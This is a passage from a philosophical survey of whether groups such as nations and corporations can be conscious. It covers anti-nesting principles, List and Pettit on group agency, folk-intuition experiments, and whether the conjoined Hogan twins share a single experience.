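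A better rule would deny consciousness to a whole only if its conscious parts play a crucial role in it, but Block objects to this as well. He imagines people smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships in patterns that exactly imitate our elementary particles. You settle in their region, eat food and breathe air made of this imitation matter, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. The people inside play a crucial role in keeping your body working, but Block sees no reason to think that you would have stopped feeling pain. He concludes that whether the whole is conscious depends on how the minds of the parts contribute to how the whole functions.

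The philosopher François Kammerer develops a rule along these lines in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*. Suppose that a whole, W, has a functional property P that would normally be enough for it to be in a conscious state S. According to his "Sophisticated Anti-Nesting Principle", W is nevertheless not in S if at least one of its parts plays a role in its functional organisation that meets both of these conditions:

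- **Condition A:** to play the role, the part must have conscious mental states that represent W, such as thoughts about what W is, does or ought to do.
- **Condition B:** if no part of W played a role of this kind, W would lose P, and would have no other functional property sufficient for S.

Under this principle, antheads, which are imagined animals with insects in place of neurons, can be conscious because the insects have no thoughts about the whole animal and ordinary neurons could do their work. You could also still be conscious if Block's tiny spaceships replaced the particles in your body, even if their crews knew about you, because real particles could do the same job.

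Kammerer thinks the United States is different. Citizens vote, pay taxes and fight wars partly because of what they think about the country, and the country could not act as it does without these thoughts. He concludes that both conditions apply and that the country's apparent mental states are not conscious.

The principle applies to particular states, so a being could have some conscious states and lack others. Suppose clever little organisms replace some of your neurons and decide to make you lecture on a theorem that no human could understand. Kammerer says you would still be conscious and hear yourself talking, but would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. That seems right, because the organisms are doing the mathematics.

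His principle would not exclude Block's original example, however. Each Chinese citizen follows a simple rule that a small machine could follow, and doesn't need to think about the whole system. Kammerer could therefore use the principle to deny that the United States is conscious, but he would need another reason to deny that a nation imitating a brain is conscious. Many people would find it more plausible to deny consciousness to the nation imitating a brain than to the United States.

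### The exchange between Schwitzgebel and Kammerer

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defense of an anti-nesting principle he has seen, but raises three objections to it.

Kammerer accepts that some groups could be conscious, including groups whose members have no idea of it. Schwitzgebel replies that he chose the United States only as the most plausible example, and that his real claim is that some existing or easily arranged groups are conscious. He adds that citizens may not be thinking about the United States as he defines it, which includes people and their computers but not the land or unharvested crops. This second point seems weaker, because a soldier who wants to defend the country is presumably thinking about something that includes its people, even if he has never considered whether it includes the crops.

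The next objection concerns the word "must" in Condition A. Schwitzgebel imagines Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and manages its video feeds from part of the Tonga Trench. On Monday Leo knows nothing about the group's mind. On Tuesday he learns of it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops work, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose part of its sight. By Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that reason. The feeds and everything the group does and reports stay the same all week. Yet if Leo had to think about the group to do his job on Wednesday, then under Condition A the group stopped seeing that part of the trench for a day.

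Kammerer could say that the job never required the thought, since Leo managed without it on Monday. Schwitzgebel thinks such a strict reading would make Condition A almost impossible to meet. Suppose all the citizens of the United States were replaced by lookalikes that had crews of tiny people inside and behaved exactly as the citizens do. By Kammerer's principle the lookalikes might not be conscious, so the country would run without their having any conscious thoughts about it. Perhaps Kammerer could reply that some of the tiny people would have to think about the country, and that they would be parts of it too. But he would still have to say when a thought is required, and wherever he drew the line, a case like Leo's might cross it without changing what the group did.

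Schwitzgebel also doubts that the principle has any support apart from the wish to exclude cases like the United States. Kammerer bases it on simplicity. We don't credit a puppet with a mind, because the puppeteer's mind explains what the puppet does, and he thinks we should treat a country the same way if its citizens' minds explain what it does. But cells and molecules could in principle explain everything a person does, and Kammerer does not conclude that people have no experiences. Group-level explanations can also be simpler. It is far quicker to say that an army landed at a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital than to list the motives of every general and private.

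Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, makes a similar point about tables. A table does nothing that its legs and top, fixed together, don't do, yet few people think it extravagant to believe in tables. This is a good reply to the claim that a group mind would always be superfluous. It does less to show that any group has a mind, because we can't see that a collection of people has experiences in the way we can see that assembled parts are a table.

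Roelofs suspects that people find group minds strange because they assume that one subject's experience cannot consist entirely of other subjects' experiences. Roelofs rejects that assumption, but a group could be conscious even if it were true. The anthead, for example, enjoys Shakespeare and its insects don't, so its enjoyment could hardly be just a combination of theirs. Defenders of group consciousness then need to explain where such new experiences come from, a difficulty Max Kramer raises in *What it might be like to be a group agent*.

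Kammerer can accept that rabbits and both alien species are conscious. He rejects only the premise that there is no principled difference between them and the United States. But he must then accept that a group's experience could depend on its members' private reasons for doing their jobs, even when those reasons make no difference to anything the group does.

### What the other ways out would cost

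Schwitzgebel discusses several other ways to avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious. One is to deny that anyone is conscious and treat the idea of consciousness as a mistake, like the idea of demonic possession. Few people will deny that they have experiences such as toothaches in order to avoid the conclusion. Another way is to reject the premise that rabbits are conscious by holding that consciousness requires language. But this would also deny experience to dogs and human babies, and the United States might still count as conscious because it issues threats and statements in words.

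Block and the philosopher John Searle would reject the premise about aliens, or at least restrict it. They hold that consciousness depends on something about our biology and not just on how a system is organised. Searle allows that very different materials might work if they had the same causal powers as a brain, but it is hard to say what those powers are. The country may have them if they include only information processing and self-monitoring. If they require neurons, the supersquids feel nothing, even though they describe their dreams.

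More recent work makes the biological view easier to defend as an account of human consciousness. Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have argued that no silicon chip could do everything a neuron does, because neurons respond to chemicals, blood flow and tiny differences in timing. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept this and grant that an experience like ours may need a body like ours, but they deny that this rules out other kinds of experience in other kinds of body. Block now holds that similarity to humans is the only sufficient reason to call anything else conscious. He can therefore doubt that the United States is conscious without naming what it lacks, but he would have to be just as doubtful about friendly aliens whose insides were different enough from ours.

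Because Schwitzgebel's argument is conditional, a person who is certain that the United States feels nothing could also accept all four premises and conclude that materialism is false. Schwitzgebel is not sure whether he has shown that the country is conscious, challenged materialists to find a better theory, or given everyone a reason to distrust general theories of the mind. He thinks every detailed theory of consciousness has some bizarre consequence, and that nobody should be very confident of materialism or its rivals.

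Rejecting materialism would not be enough to avoid the conclusion. Chalmers is not a materialist, but he thinks that the laws of nature connect experience with functional organisation, so on his view a country with the right organisation would be conscious. To escape the argument, a dualist would have to deny that organisation is enough for experience and explain what rabbits have, besides organisation, that the United States lacks.

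## The view that groups know and act but feel nothing

Schwitzgebel treats what a country does as evidence of what it feels. Many philosophers who study groups accept that a company or a court can have beliefs and aims of its own, but deny that it has conscious experience. List defends this view, building on an account of group agency that he and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out in a 2011 book.

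### What makes a group an agent

List and Pettit define agents in general, then ask whether any groups meet the definition. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires. It can also act on its beliefs to get what it wants. The definition doesn't require a brain. A thermostat barely meets it, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on, but List sees little point in calling it an agent when its mechanism explains everything it does more simply.

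A firm fits much better, since it keeps accounts, sets yearly targets and hires or borrows to meet them. The people who happen to be in a supermarket at the same moment don't fit at all, because nothing organises them into a system with a common aim. Economists explain how firms behave in a market by treating each firm as an agent that pursues its goals rationally. List argues that we should normally believe in the things our best theories refer to, and so should believe in group agents. An opponent could reply that economists are using a convenient shorthand for what managers and workers do.

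Two people carrying a piano downstairs are not a group agent, because their individual intentions explain what they do. A firm or a court, by contrast, has procedures for settling what the organisation itself thinks, and its members may disagree with the result.

### How a court can disagree with its judges

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

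| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but if the court adopted the majority's answer to each of the three questions, it would hold that both conditions for liability were met and that the defendant was not liable. It could avoid this contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think otherwise.

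With a third condition, the court could even reach a verdict that every judge rejects. Suppose the breach must also have caused a loss, and each judge thinks a different one of the three conditions was not met. Each condition would still pass by two votes to one, so the court would find the defendant liable, even though all three judges think the defendant is not.

This example is a better reason to credit groups with their own judgements than economists' habits are. We can't work out the court's judgement on liability just by counting the judges' views on liability. We also need their views on the other questions and the rule for combining them. But we need nothing else, so the example gives no reason to suppose that the court has an experience of finding someone liable.

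### From awareness to experience

List grants that the FBI can literally be aware of a fact, in the sense that it explicitly accepts the fact and can draw on it and report it. An organisation hit by a scandal can turn its attention to the problem and adopt a new code of conduct. List also finds something like sleep in his own university, which closes its offices over a vacation and "wakes up" only in an emergency, such as a scandal in the press.

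All of this could be true whether or not the organisation feels anything. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that works exactly as a person does but has no experience. List thinks the idea of a zombie is coherent even if none exist, and concludes that we can't tell whether a system has experience just from how it works.

Szanto (2014), in *How to Share a Mind*, defends a "zombie conception" of group minds, in which experience is not among the requirements for having a mind. On this account, a group has a mind if it has beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent and responsive to evidence, and brings them together into a single point of view from which it decides what to think and do. The group must also be able to state its conclusions and revise its other attitudes to fit them.

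But the possibility of a zombie doesn't show that any actual group is one. The same gap between function and experience is compatible with a firm that does feel something. To decide whether a group is conscious, List needs a principle that connects function to experience.

### How the verdict depends on the bridge principle

List calls such a connection a "psycho-physical bridge principle", which states the conditions that a system's functioning must satisfy for the system to have experience. Some materialists would regard the correct principle as a necessary truth, while Chalmers would regard it as a law of nature that could have been different. Either way, List thinks the principle should give the right answers in clear cases, without arbitrary exceptions. It should imply that people, chimpanzees and dogs are conscious and that tables and combustion engines are not.

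List considers several candidates, which give very different verdicts on groups.

| What experience goes with | Verdict on groups | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any agency or thinking | Group agents are conscious | Simple robots would be conscious too |
| Agency or thinking above some level of complexity | Some groups may be conscious | Any threshold risks being arbitrary |
| Representing one's own mental states | Suitably organised groups could be conscious | Most animals might not qualify |
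| A living brain like a mammal's | Groups are not conscious | A patient in a coma has one |
| Such a brain with synchronised activity | Groups are not conscious | Activity is also synchronised in generalised seizures, when people lose consciousness |
| Any information processing | Groups are conscious | So is almost everything else |
| A "global workspace" | Some groups could be conscious | It may explain only awareness |
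| Integrated information | Groups have very little experience, if any | The theory is controversial |

A global workspace is a central exchange that collects information from specialised parts of a system and makes it available to the rest. In a company, a daily briefing that combined reports from every department and went out to all of them might serve as one. List accepts that a group could have such a workspace but doubts that this is enough for experience. He prefers a principle based on integrated information, and he expects real organisations to have very little of it.

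Principles based on what a system does tend to count groups as conscious, while those based on living brains exclude them. This makes it hard to choose a principle without already having a view about groups. List's clear cases help to eliminate some principles, but they are all animals or ordinary objects, so two principles could give the same results for all of them and still differ on whether the FBI is conscious.

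List's objection to the global workspace theory is also less decisive than it seems. Following Chalmers, he argues that the theory doesn't explain why information in the workspace is experienced rather than merely available. But one could also ask why integrated information is accompanied by experience.

### Pettit's mild form of group consciousness

Pettit has moved away from the view that groups lack consciousness altogether. In 2003 he wrote that groups could have minds of their own, and that one could accept this while denying any kind of collective consciousness. In his 2018 article "Consciousness Incorporated", he accepts a form of group consciousness, which he wants to be substantial enough to interest philosophers without being too "challenging and mysterious". In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel contrasts this mild view with his own and says he cannot tell exactly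 what Pettit is committed to about experience.

If Pettit means only that a company can form a view, know that it holds it and speak up for it, he is describing what List calls awareness, and the two former co-authors agree. If he means that there is something it is like for the company to hold the view, he disagrees with List and is much closer to Schwitzgebel. Even a small amount of experience in a company would seem mysterious.

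### What people say about Acme Corporation

The way people talk seems to support List, since they readily say a company wants something but rarely say it is in pain. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested this with sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corporation. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, describe these experiments and argue that they don't show what Knobe and Prinz thought.

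In one experiment, people rated ten sentences from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five described states such as believing that profits would rise or intending to release a product, and received average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five described experiences, such as feeling excruciating pain or vividly imagining a purple square, and received average ratings from 2.1 to 4.7. Sytsma and Machery repeated the experiment with 51 University of Pittsburgh students and found a similar gap.

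Knobe and Prinz also tested the effect of the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged only 2.8. The corresponding averages for being upset were 5.3 and 1.9. They concluded that people will attribute regret to a company but not the feeling of regret. However, the versions without "feeling" also mentioned what the company regretted or was upset about, which may have made them sound more natural. In some later studies with better matched sentences, the difference disappeared.

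Knobe and Prinz thought that people were reacting to what a company is made of. They had asked another group of people about a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average answer of 5.6 on a 7-point scale, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A chair is physically very unlike a human being, so people seemed reluctant to attribute feelings to Acme because it consists of other agents.

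Sytsma and Machery offer a simpler explanation. People might reject "Acme is experiencing great joy" because companies don't do what joyful people do, without having any view about whether companies are conscious. Acme can't smile, laugh or cry, while people might imagine a magic chair behaving as if it were happy. Sytsma and Machery had 22 people rate sentences about behavior that didn't mention experience. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" received an average rating of 6.2, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" received 1.2. This gap was about as large as the one between sentences about beliefs and sentences about experiences.

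Knobe and Prinz had anticipated this objection. They imagined a department at Microsoft that monitors the company's cash flow. When cash runs low, it warns the other departments, which stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Knobe and Prinz thought this resembled depression closely enough in its causes and effects. Sytsma and Machery reply that people who read a sentence about Acme are unlikely to imagine anything so specific, and that the company's behavior would still look very different from a depressed person's.

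Culture also affects the answers. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that participants in both the United States and Hong Kong were less willing to attribute experiences to groups than to individuals, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. List quotes their conclusion that the intuition that groups have no experience is "to some extent, culturally specific". Huebner and his colleagues suggest that ideas about who can act may partly explain the difference, because earlier research found that East Asian participants were more willing than Western ones to treat groups as agents.

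### What the intuitions are worth

These studies are evidence about how people think and talk. They would be evidence about groups themselves only if people could detect whether a group is conscious, and nobody has explained how they could. People who watch short films of moving circles and triangles also describe the shapes as wanting things, which doesn't show that shapes have desires. The high ratings for Acme's beliefs and the low ratings for its pain therefore don't establish either that companies have beliefs or that they feel nothing.

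Most people may not have the concept that the studies were meant to test. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter (2022) reviews work by experimenters who argue that there is no everyday concept of consciousness, and by others who argue that people don't think Microsoft feels regret. If people have no such concept, their reluctance to say that Microsoft feels regret can't be a judgement that it lacks experience in the philosophers' sense.

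The cultural difference weakens any argument that relies on group consciousness seeming obviously absurd to everyone, though it doesn't prove the intuition wrong, since one culture could be right. Block's objection to functionalism relies partly on the intuition that a nation imitating a brain would feel nothing. If the strength of that intuition depends on where a person grew up, Block needs other support for it, such as his view that human biology may matter to experience.

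### Whether belief requires experience

Overgaard and Salice (2019) challenge List more directly. In *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, they argue that he can't separate belief from experience, because a group without experience has no beliefs either. In *Can groups believe that p?*, Overgaard gives the example of Boeing, whose press releases suggested that it believed new software could fix the problems with its 737 Max aircraft. On this argument, if Boeing isn't conscious, it never literally believed that.

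Their argument starts from the near-truism that believing something means taking it to be true, which they call endorsing it. They claim that a person endorses something only if they are disposed to consciously judge it true. This allows for standing beliefs, like Inga's about the museum's address. But if someone is awake, clear-headed and honestly considering whether Paris is the capital of France, and it still doesn't seem true to them, they don't believe it. A group with no experience could never make a conscious judgement, so it couldn't meet this condition.

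Overgaard and Salice support the claim by ruling out other accounts of endorsement. Representing something as true is not enough, since people do that when they assume a claim for the sake of argument. Drawing conclusions from a claim is not enough, because someone can work out what would follow from a theory they reject. Behavior is not enough either, as they show with an example from the philosopher William Alston. A military commander has to act without reliable information about the enemy's position, so he assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives his orders accordingly. He may behave just like someone who believes it, although he has no settled opinion.

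They also point to information that guides people who have no belief about it. Native English speakers can tell that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is wrong, even if they can't state the rule it breaks. Something in their minds may represent the rule, but they don't believe it the way a grammarian does. A firm's records and procedures might similarly guide its behavior without giving it beliefs.

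This could be answered by saying that belief requires only awareness, which List thinks a firm can have. Overgaard and Salice reply that judgement, in their sense, is an experience, because the claim has to *seem* true to whoever makes it. They also doubt that anything without experience could have awareness. If they are right about that, List is wrong about the FBI's awareness as well as its beliefs.

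Overgaard and Salice's case against purely functional accounts of belief is incomplete, because they mostly consider one function at a time. The commander may give the same orders as someone who held the belief, but he would say that he doesn't know where the enemy is, and he would look for ways to prepare for being wrong. A court that has found a defendant liable states this as its finding, gives reasons and treats the matter as settled in later proceedings. A functionalist could say that belief consists in this whole pattern. Overgaard and Salice could insist that the pattern amounts to endorsement only when someone consciously accepts the claim, but that is the point List disputes.

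Otto's notebook might pass their test even though a company fails it, because Otto can read the address and consciously judge that the museum is there. Extended minds differ from group minds because the stored belief can belong to Otto, who is conscious, whereas a company's records are available to its conscious employees but not, on List's view, to a conscious company.

Overgaard and Salice leave open whether groups have states that resemble beliefs without being beliefs. List could accept that groups have only these belief-like states and keep most of his theory, since economists could still use them to explain what firms do. But he would have to give up the claim that firms believe things in the same sense as people.

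### What companies are owed

List thinks companies should not have the same rights as people because companies lack conscious experience. He and Pettit had argued that an oil company should be responsible for its spills, but that its rights should depend on whether they serve individuals. The right to make contracts is easy to justify this way because employees and customers benefit from it. Critics asked why List and Pettit treated companies and people so differently after defining agency the same way for both.

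List later argued that an agent matters morally for its own sake only if it can have experiences. People have that capacity, but group agents have almost none, if any. He applies this to *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to corporations' political spending. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that corporations have no beliefs or desires. List would disagree, but he holds that a corporation has no claim to free speech in its own right.

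A defender of the Court's ruling could still accept List's view and argue that corporate speech serves the people who hear it or who speak through the company. List's principle only rules out defending corporate speech for the company's own sake.

His position also assumes that a company can be responsible without being conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* discusses an objection from the philosopher Matthew Baddorf, who argues that a thing must be capable of consciousness to have a mind, and must have a mind to be accountable for what it does. On that view, only the people involved could be accountable for an oil spill.

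Pettit disagrees, arguing in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that any "conversable" agent, roughly one that others can reason with and hold to what it says, is fit to be held responsible, and that corporations are conversable. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) argues that firms can also meet Immanuel Kant's demanding conditions for moral agency without consciousness, for example by acting on principles that everyone could follow and treating people as more than a means to profit.

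If Pettit is right, a company can deserve blame even though it cannot feel guilty. A fine might still lead it to change its safety rules, but only its shareholders, staff and customers could suffer from the penalty.

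## The view that two people can have the same experience

List argues against the view that companies have feelings of their own. Someone who accepts his argument can still ask whether two people could share a single feeling.

When two people burn their fingers on a stove, each normally has their own pain. However closely the pains match, one could stop while the other continued. The more radical claim is that two people can have a single experience, just as they can have the same grandmother.

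Most people assume that two people can't have the same experience. The philosopher Colin McGinn, quoted in The Walrus article *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, remarked that you can't look at a friend who is staring at something green and see the greenness of her experience. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsense to ask someone with a headache whether they were sure they were the one in pain. Both remarks fit the idea that experiences are private, meaning that each belongs to only one person and nobody else can feel it.

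If one experience could have two owners, we could no longer tell experiences apart by whose they are. Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, adds that sharing would partly answer an old doubt about whether other people's experiences are like our own, because some of theirs would be ours. He does not mean that two minds would combine into one, which *When Two Become One*, a paper on linking brains by machine, calls a "mind merger".

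### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Cochrane's argument is about Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born joined at the head in Vancouver on 25 October 2006. Scans show what looks like a thin band of tissue running between their brains. Their neurosurgeon calls it a thalamic bridge because he believes it connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. Signals from every sense except smell pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex. Doctors thought that trying to separate the twins could kill them, and the family decided against it.

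Almost everything known about what the bridge does comes from journalists and film-makers. In 2020 Cochrane knew of no thorough, peer-reviewed report on the twins. He relied on television documentaries and newspaper articles, but warned that documentaries tend to select incidents for entertainment value. Kang still knew of no controlled studies when writing *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* (2022). Salisbury, who wrote *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective* (2023), asked to interview the twins but could not because they were under a media contract.

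The most detailed article is *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011), by Susan Dominus, who spent five days with the family when the girls were four. Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista couldn't see it, and Krista said, "Now do me." When Krista gulped some juice, Tatiana put a hand just below her breastbone and said, "Whoa!" Their neurologist handed Tatiana a toy turkey, out of Krista's sight, and asked Krista what it was. Krista answered, "Robin?" At other times the twins didn't sense what was happening to each other.

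David Carmel, a neuroscientist, suggested to Dominus that a twin might feel her sister's tiny movements and guess from them. This could explain the robin, but it is a less convincing explanation of a test the neurosurgeon did when the girls were two. He covered Krista's eyes and recorded electrical activity from her scalp while a strobe light flashed in Tatiana's eyes. The recording showed a strong response from the part of Krista's brain that handles vision, and the test also worked with the twins' roles reversed. He never published the results, and some neuroscientists think the method is poor at showing which brain region is active. The test is still fair evidence that signals cross the bridge, though not that Krista saw the light.

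Later reports describe a wider range of abilities. According to their mother, Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, and Krista can see through one of Tatiana's. With her eyes covered, each can say where someone is touching the other. *'God made it so they would never have to be alone'*, in Maclean's, describes Tatiana almost gagging when Krista eats a pickle. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana can't stand it, although Cochrane says Tatiana is the one who likes it.

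Tatiana can apparently move Krista's right arm, and Krista can move Tatiana's left leg. Each twin also seems able to move all of her own limbs, so both girls may control those two limbs. Nobody has reported that the twins share what they hear, but that would be harder to test informally. They say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment.

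Two incidents in a 2017 documentary are especially relevant to whether the twins share experiences. In the first, one twin says, "My sister has a headache," but both are in distress. Later, an interviewer asks who gets the headache, and Tatiana replies, "Both of us." Cochrane thinks the headache began with Tatiana. Kang thinks it began with Krista, because after the remark about the headache, the girls' grandfather touches Krista and the same voice tells him not to touch "my sister".

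In the other incident, the twins fell while sledging and Tatiana landed on her bottom. Krista said afterwards that she had felt it but it hadn't hurt. She had cried too, because her sister was hurt. The headache looks like one pain that both girls had, whereas in the fall Krista seems to have felt the blow without the unpleasantness.

Everyone who knows the twins treats them as two people. They have different personalities, they argue with each other, and one can sleep while the other is awake. When they were four, as their mother dressed them in different colours, Krista announced, "I am just me," and Tatiana said the same. In 2015 Tatiana had a severe seizure in a swimming pool, and Krista cried out that her sister was dead, saying she could no longer feel her.

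### Three readings of the evidence

Cochrane considers three possibilities. The twins might have a single consciousness, two that partly overlap, or two that are completely separate.

He thinks a single consciousness is unlikely but surprisingly hard to rule out. Different personalities don't exclude it, because people with dissociative identity disorder arguably have several personalities within one stream of experience. One twin can sleep while the other is awake, but that doesn't exclude it either, since some animals sleep with half their brain at a time. The best evidence against it is that each twin believes she can do things the other can't. If only Krista can move Krista's legs, then presumably only Krista has the feeling of moving them.

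The twins' experiences might instead overlap. On this view, when someone strokes Krista's cheek, there is one sensation, and both girls have it. Krista has it along with a feeling of control over her left arm, and Tatiana along with a feeling of control over her right arm. One of them might attend to the sensation or enjoy it while the other doesn't. (Philosophers have proposed a similar overlap within a single person to explain split-brain patients.) A dualist could accept this view too, by holding that the twins share a single nonphysical property.

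If the overlap is real, at least one twin's experience has part of its physical basis outside her own brain. This would contradict the brain-only view as usually stated. Its defenders could probably accept this, because the part outside her brain is still living brain tissue, like the clump of neurons that Vold imagined wearing around the ear.

The remaining possibility is that the twins have separate experiences that match, which could happen in two ways. The signal might divide before either girl is conscious of it, which is how the neurosurgeon explained the strobe test. He compared the signal to electricity in a wire that splits in two, with each girl's visual cortex handling its own branch. Alternatively, Krista might feel the touch first, and information about her experience might then cross the bridge and produce a second, similar experience in Tatiana.

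Nothing the twins say or do could show whether they share an experience or have two matching ones. If both describe a pain in the same words, the bridge may have produced a very accurate copy of one twin's pain in the other. If they react differently, they may still be feeling one pain but have different attitudes to it. Brain scans would help only in some cases. If the matching activity in the two brains were clearly out of sync, there would probably be two experiences. If it were synchronized, it could come from two separate processes or one large circuit.

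Cochrane nevertheless thinks there is a real difference, because an experiment could reveal it in principle. The experimenter would try to change how a seemingly shared experience feels to Krista without changing how it feels to Tatiana. If this is possible, the twins have two experiences, and otherwise they have one. The experimenter would have to alter the sensation, not just Krista's attention to it or her ability to report it. Neuroscientists don't have such fine control over the brain, and the attempt would be too invasive. Even repeated failures might only mean that the technique was too crude.

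### Where a pain becomes conscious

Since no available test can settle the matter, Cochrane argues from how brains work in general. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where all information comes together and becomes conscious. Different regions process colour, edges and movement. He infers that the experience of colour occurs where the brain processes colour, not in a later region that receives a copy. Copying would be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse what is already there. Damage to particular sites also disrupts particular aspects of experience, and stimulating such sites can produce them.

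He applies this idea to pain because the brain does important work on pain in the thalamus, where the twins are connected, and some of the work happens even earlier. Most of the work on vision comes after the thalamus. The twins also seem to feel each other's pains automatically, whereas they have to make an effort to "tune in" to what the other sees. Suppose that Krista hurts her right arm and both girls feel it. Cochrane's argument then runs as follows:

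1. Krista's nervous system processes the pain up to and including her thalamus.
2. Tatiana can feel the pain only by drawing on that processing, since the signal has no other route to her brain.
3. The aspects of the pain that this processing deals with are conscious at the place where it deals with them.
4. So when both girls are conscious of those aspects, they have one experience between them.

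Later processing may differ between the twins, including whatever lets each twin locate the pain or decide what to do about it. The argument therefore implies that they share a significant part of the pain, but not necessarily all of it.

Cochrane cites a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and other bodily sensations. The man couldn't locate a pain in his arm but still felt something unpleasant "somewhere between his shoulder and hand". This suggests that the unpleasantness of pain doesn't depend on that region. But the case is awkward to compare with the sledging incident, because Krista seems to have missed the unpleasantness when Tatiana fell.

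Several theories of consciousness imply that activity in and before the thalamus can't be conscious by itself. Jesse Prinz holds that a sensation becomes conscious only when later processing has integrated it and made it available to working memory. Bayne holds that the parts of an experience become conscious only together. On either theory, the twins could share the early processing of a pain while each becomes conscious of it through activity in her own brain.

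The global workspace theory raises a similar problem. Salisbury asks whether the bridge gives the twins a single workspace or passes information between two. Supporters of the theory often compare the workspace to a bulletin board. If the cortex is the board and the thalamus only sends information to it, Salisbury thinks there are probably two boards. Each girl would then have her own experience of the world and receive information from her sister. This conclusion is partly guesswork, because nobody knows exactly which parts of the two thalami the bridge connects.

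Cochrane replies that the process that makes a pain conscious may happen in a different place from the pain's content. Each twin may need wider activity in her own brain to become aware of the pain. But as far as anyone can tell, that activity only synchronises with the site where the pain is processed or exchanges simple signals with it. It doesn't carry a second copy of how the pain feels. Cochrane regards that feeling as the essential part of the experience, and he thinks the twins share a single instance of it. He accepts that sharing is impossible if consciousness consists entirely of combining information across a whole brain.

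This reply doesn't seem to be enough. If Prinz is right, the processing in Krista's thalamus feels like nothing until wider brain activity takes it up, so the experience might consist of both together. In that case, the twins would have two experiences with a part in common, like two walkers whose experiences both include the same map, even if the brain never copies anything. To show that there is only one experience, Cochrane has to show that the early processing alone makes up the experience of pain, and his evidence against copying doesn't show that.

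The argument works better if, as Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold, individual brain areas can make their contents conscious regardless of what happens elsewhere in the brain. Cortex that surgeons have disconnected shows sleep-like activity, which is slight evidence against this theory, although that cortex may just be in the wrong state to produce experience.

### One note in two chords

Another worry is that how a sensation feels may depend too much on a person's other experiences for two people to share it. In White's illusion, identical patches look lighter or darker depending on the colours around them. A single flash of light can look like two flashes to someone who feels two taps at the same time. The same food can seem to taste quite different to a person who finds it disgusting and a person who loves it. If Krista's other experiences change how a sensation feels to her, and Tatiana's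 change how it feels to Tatiana, they may have no single sensation to share.

Cochrane answers with an example from music. Suppose the twins share the experience of hearing the note D. One hears it with an F sharp, which makes a major third, and the other hears it with an F natural, which makes a minor third. The two combinations sound different, but a listener can pick out what the D contributes to each. Cochrane concludes that an experience can have parts with qualities of their own, and that two people could share such a part even if the rest of their experience differed.

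Two people can share part of an experience only if nothing outside that part changes how it feels. Cochrane thinks seeing the flash and tasting the food can meet this condition. Someone who seems to see two flashes may be misinterpreting one, and someone who hates a flavour may associate it with different things, or notice different details, than someone who likes it. Tatiana's disgust at the pickle would then be her own reaction to a taste that both girls experience.

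He is less sure about White's illusion, and suggests that the twins might both be subject to it because they can see through each other's eyes. But if one of them saw only the patch and the other also saw the colours around it, the patch could look lighter to one than to the other, and they could hardly be sharing a single experience of its shade. This worry doesn't rule out sharing in general, because the chord shows that some experiences have parts that stay the same in different surroundings. It is harder to say whether pain is like this. If being unpleasant is part of what a pain is, then a pain that hurts Tatiana but not Krista is at most partly shared.

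### What would still be private

Kang argues that even if the twins do share a pain, Tatiana does not know Krista's mind as directly as she knows her own. Feeling the headache is enough to justify Tatiana's belief that she herself is in pain. To be justified in believing that *Krista* is in pain, she also has to rely on having learned that when one twin feels a pain, the other normally does too. If she found out that this was no longer true, she would lose her justification for believing that Krista was in pain, but not for believing that she was in pain herself.

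Kang also suspects that the twins couldn't tell from how a shared pain felt that they were sharing it. On this account, a shared experience would not be private in one sense, because it would have two owners. But each twin would still know about her own side of it in a way that she didn't know about her sister's.

Langland-Hassan, in *Introspective Misidentification*, argues that one twin might instead be aware, by introspection, of an experience that belonged only to her sister, and mistake it for her own. Wittgenstein's supposedly nonsensical question would then make sense. Langland-Hassan doesn't claim that this happens to the twins, only that it is logically possible and that nothing we know rules it out.

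Salisbury objects that a person can misidentify the owner of a pain only if they have identified an owner. A twin who feels a pain and says "I'm in pain" hasn't identified one. It is also hard to see how she could feel the pain without being one of its subjects. Tatiana's statement that they both had the headache fits sharing better. Kang points out that neither twin has ever disowned such an experience.

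### Parents who grieve together

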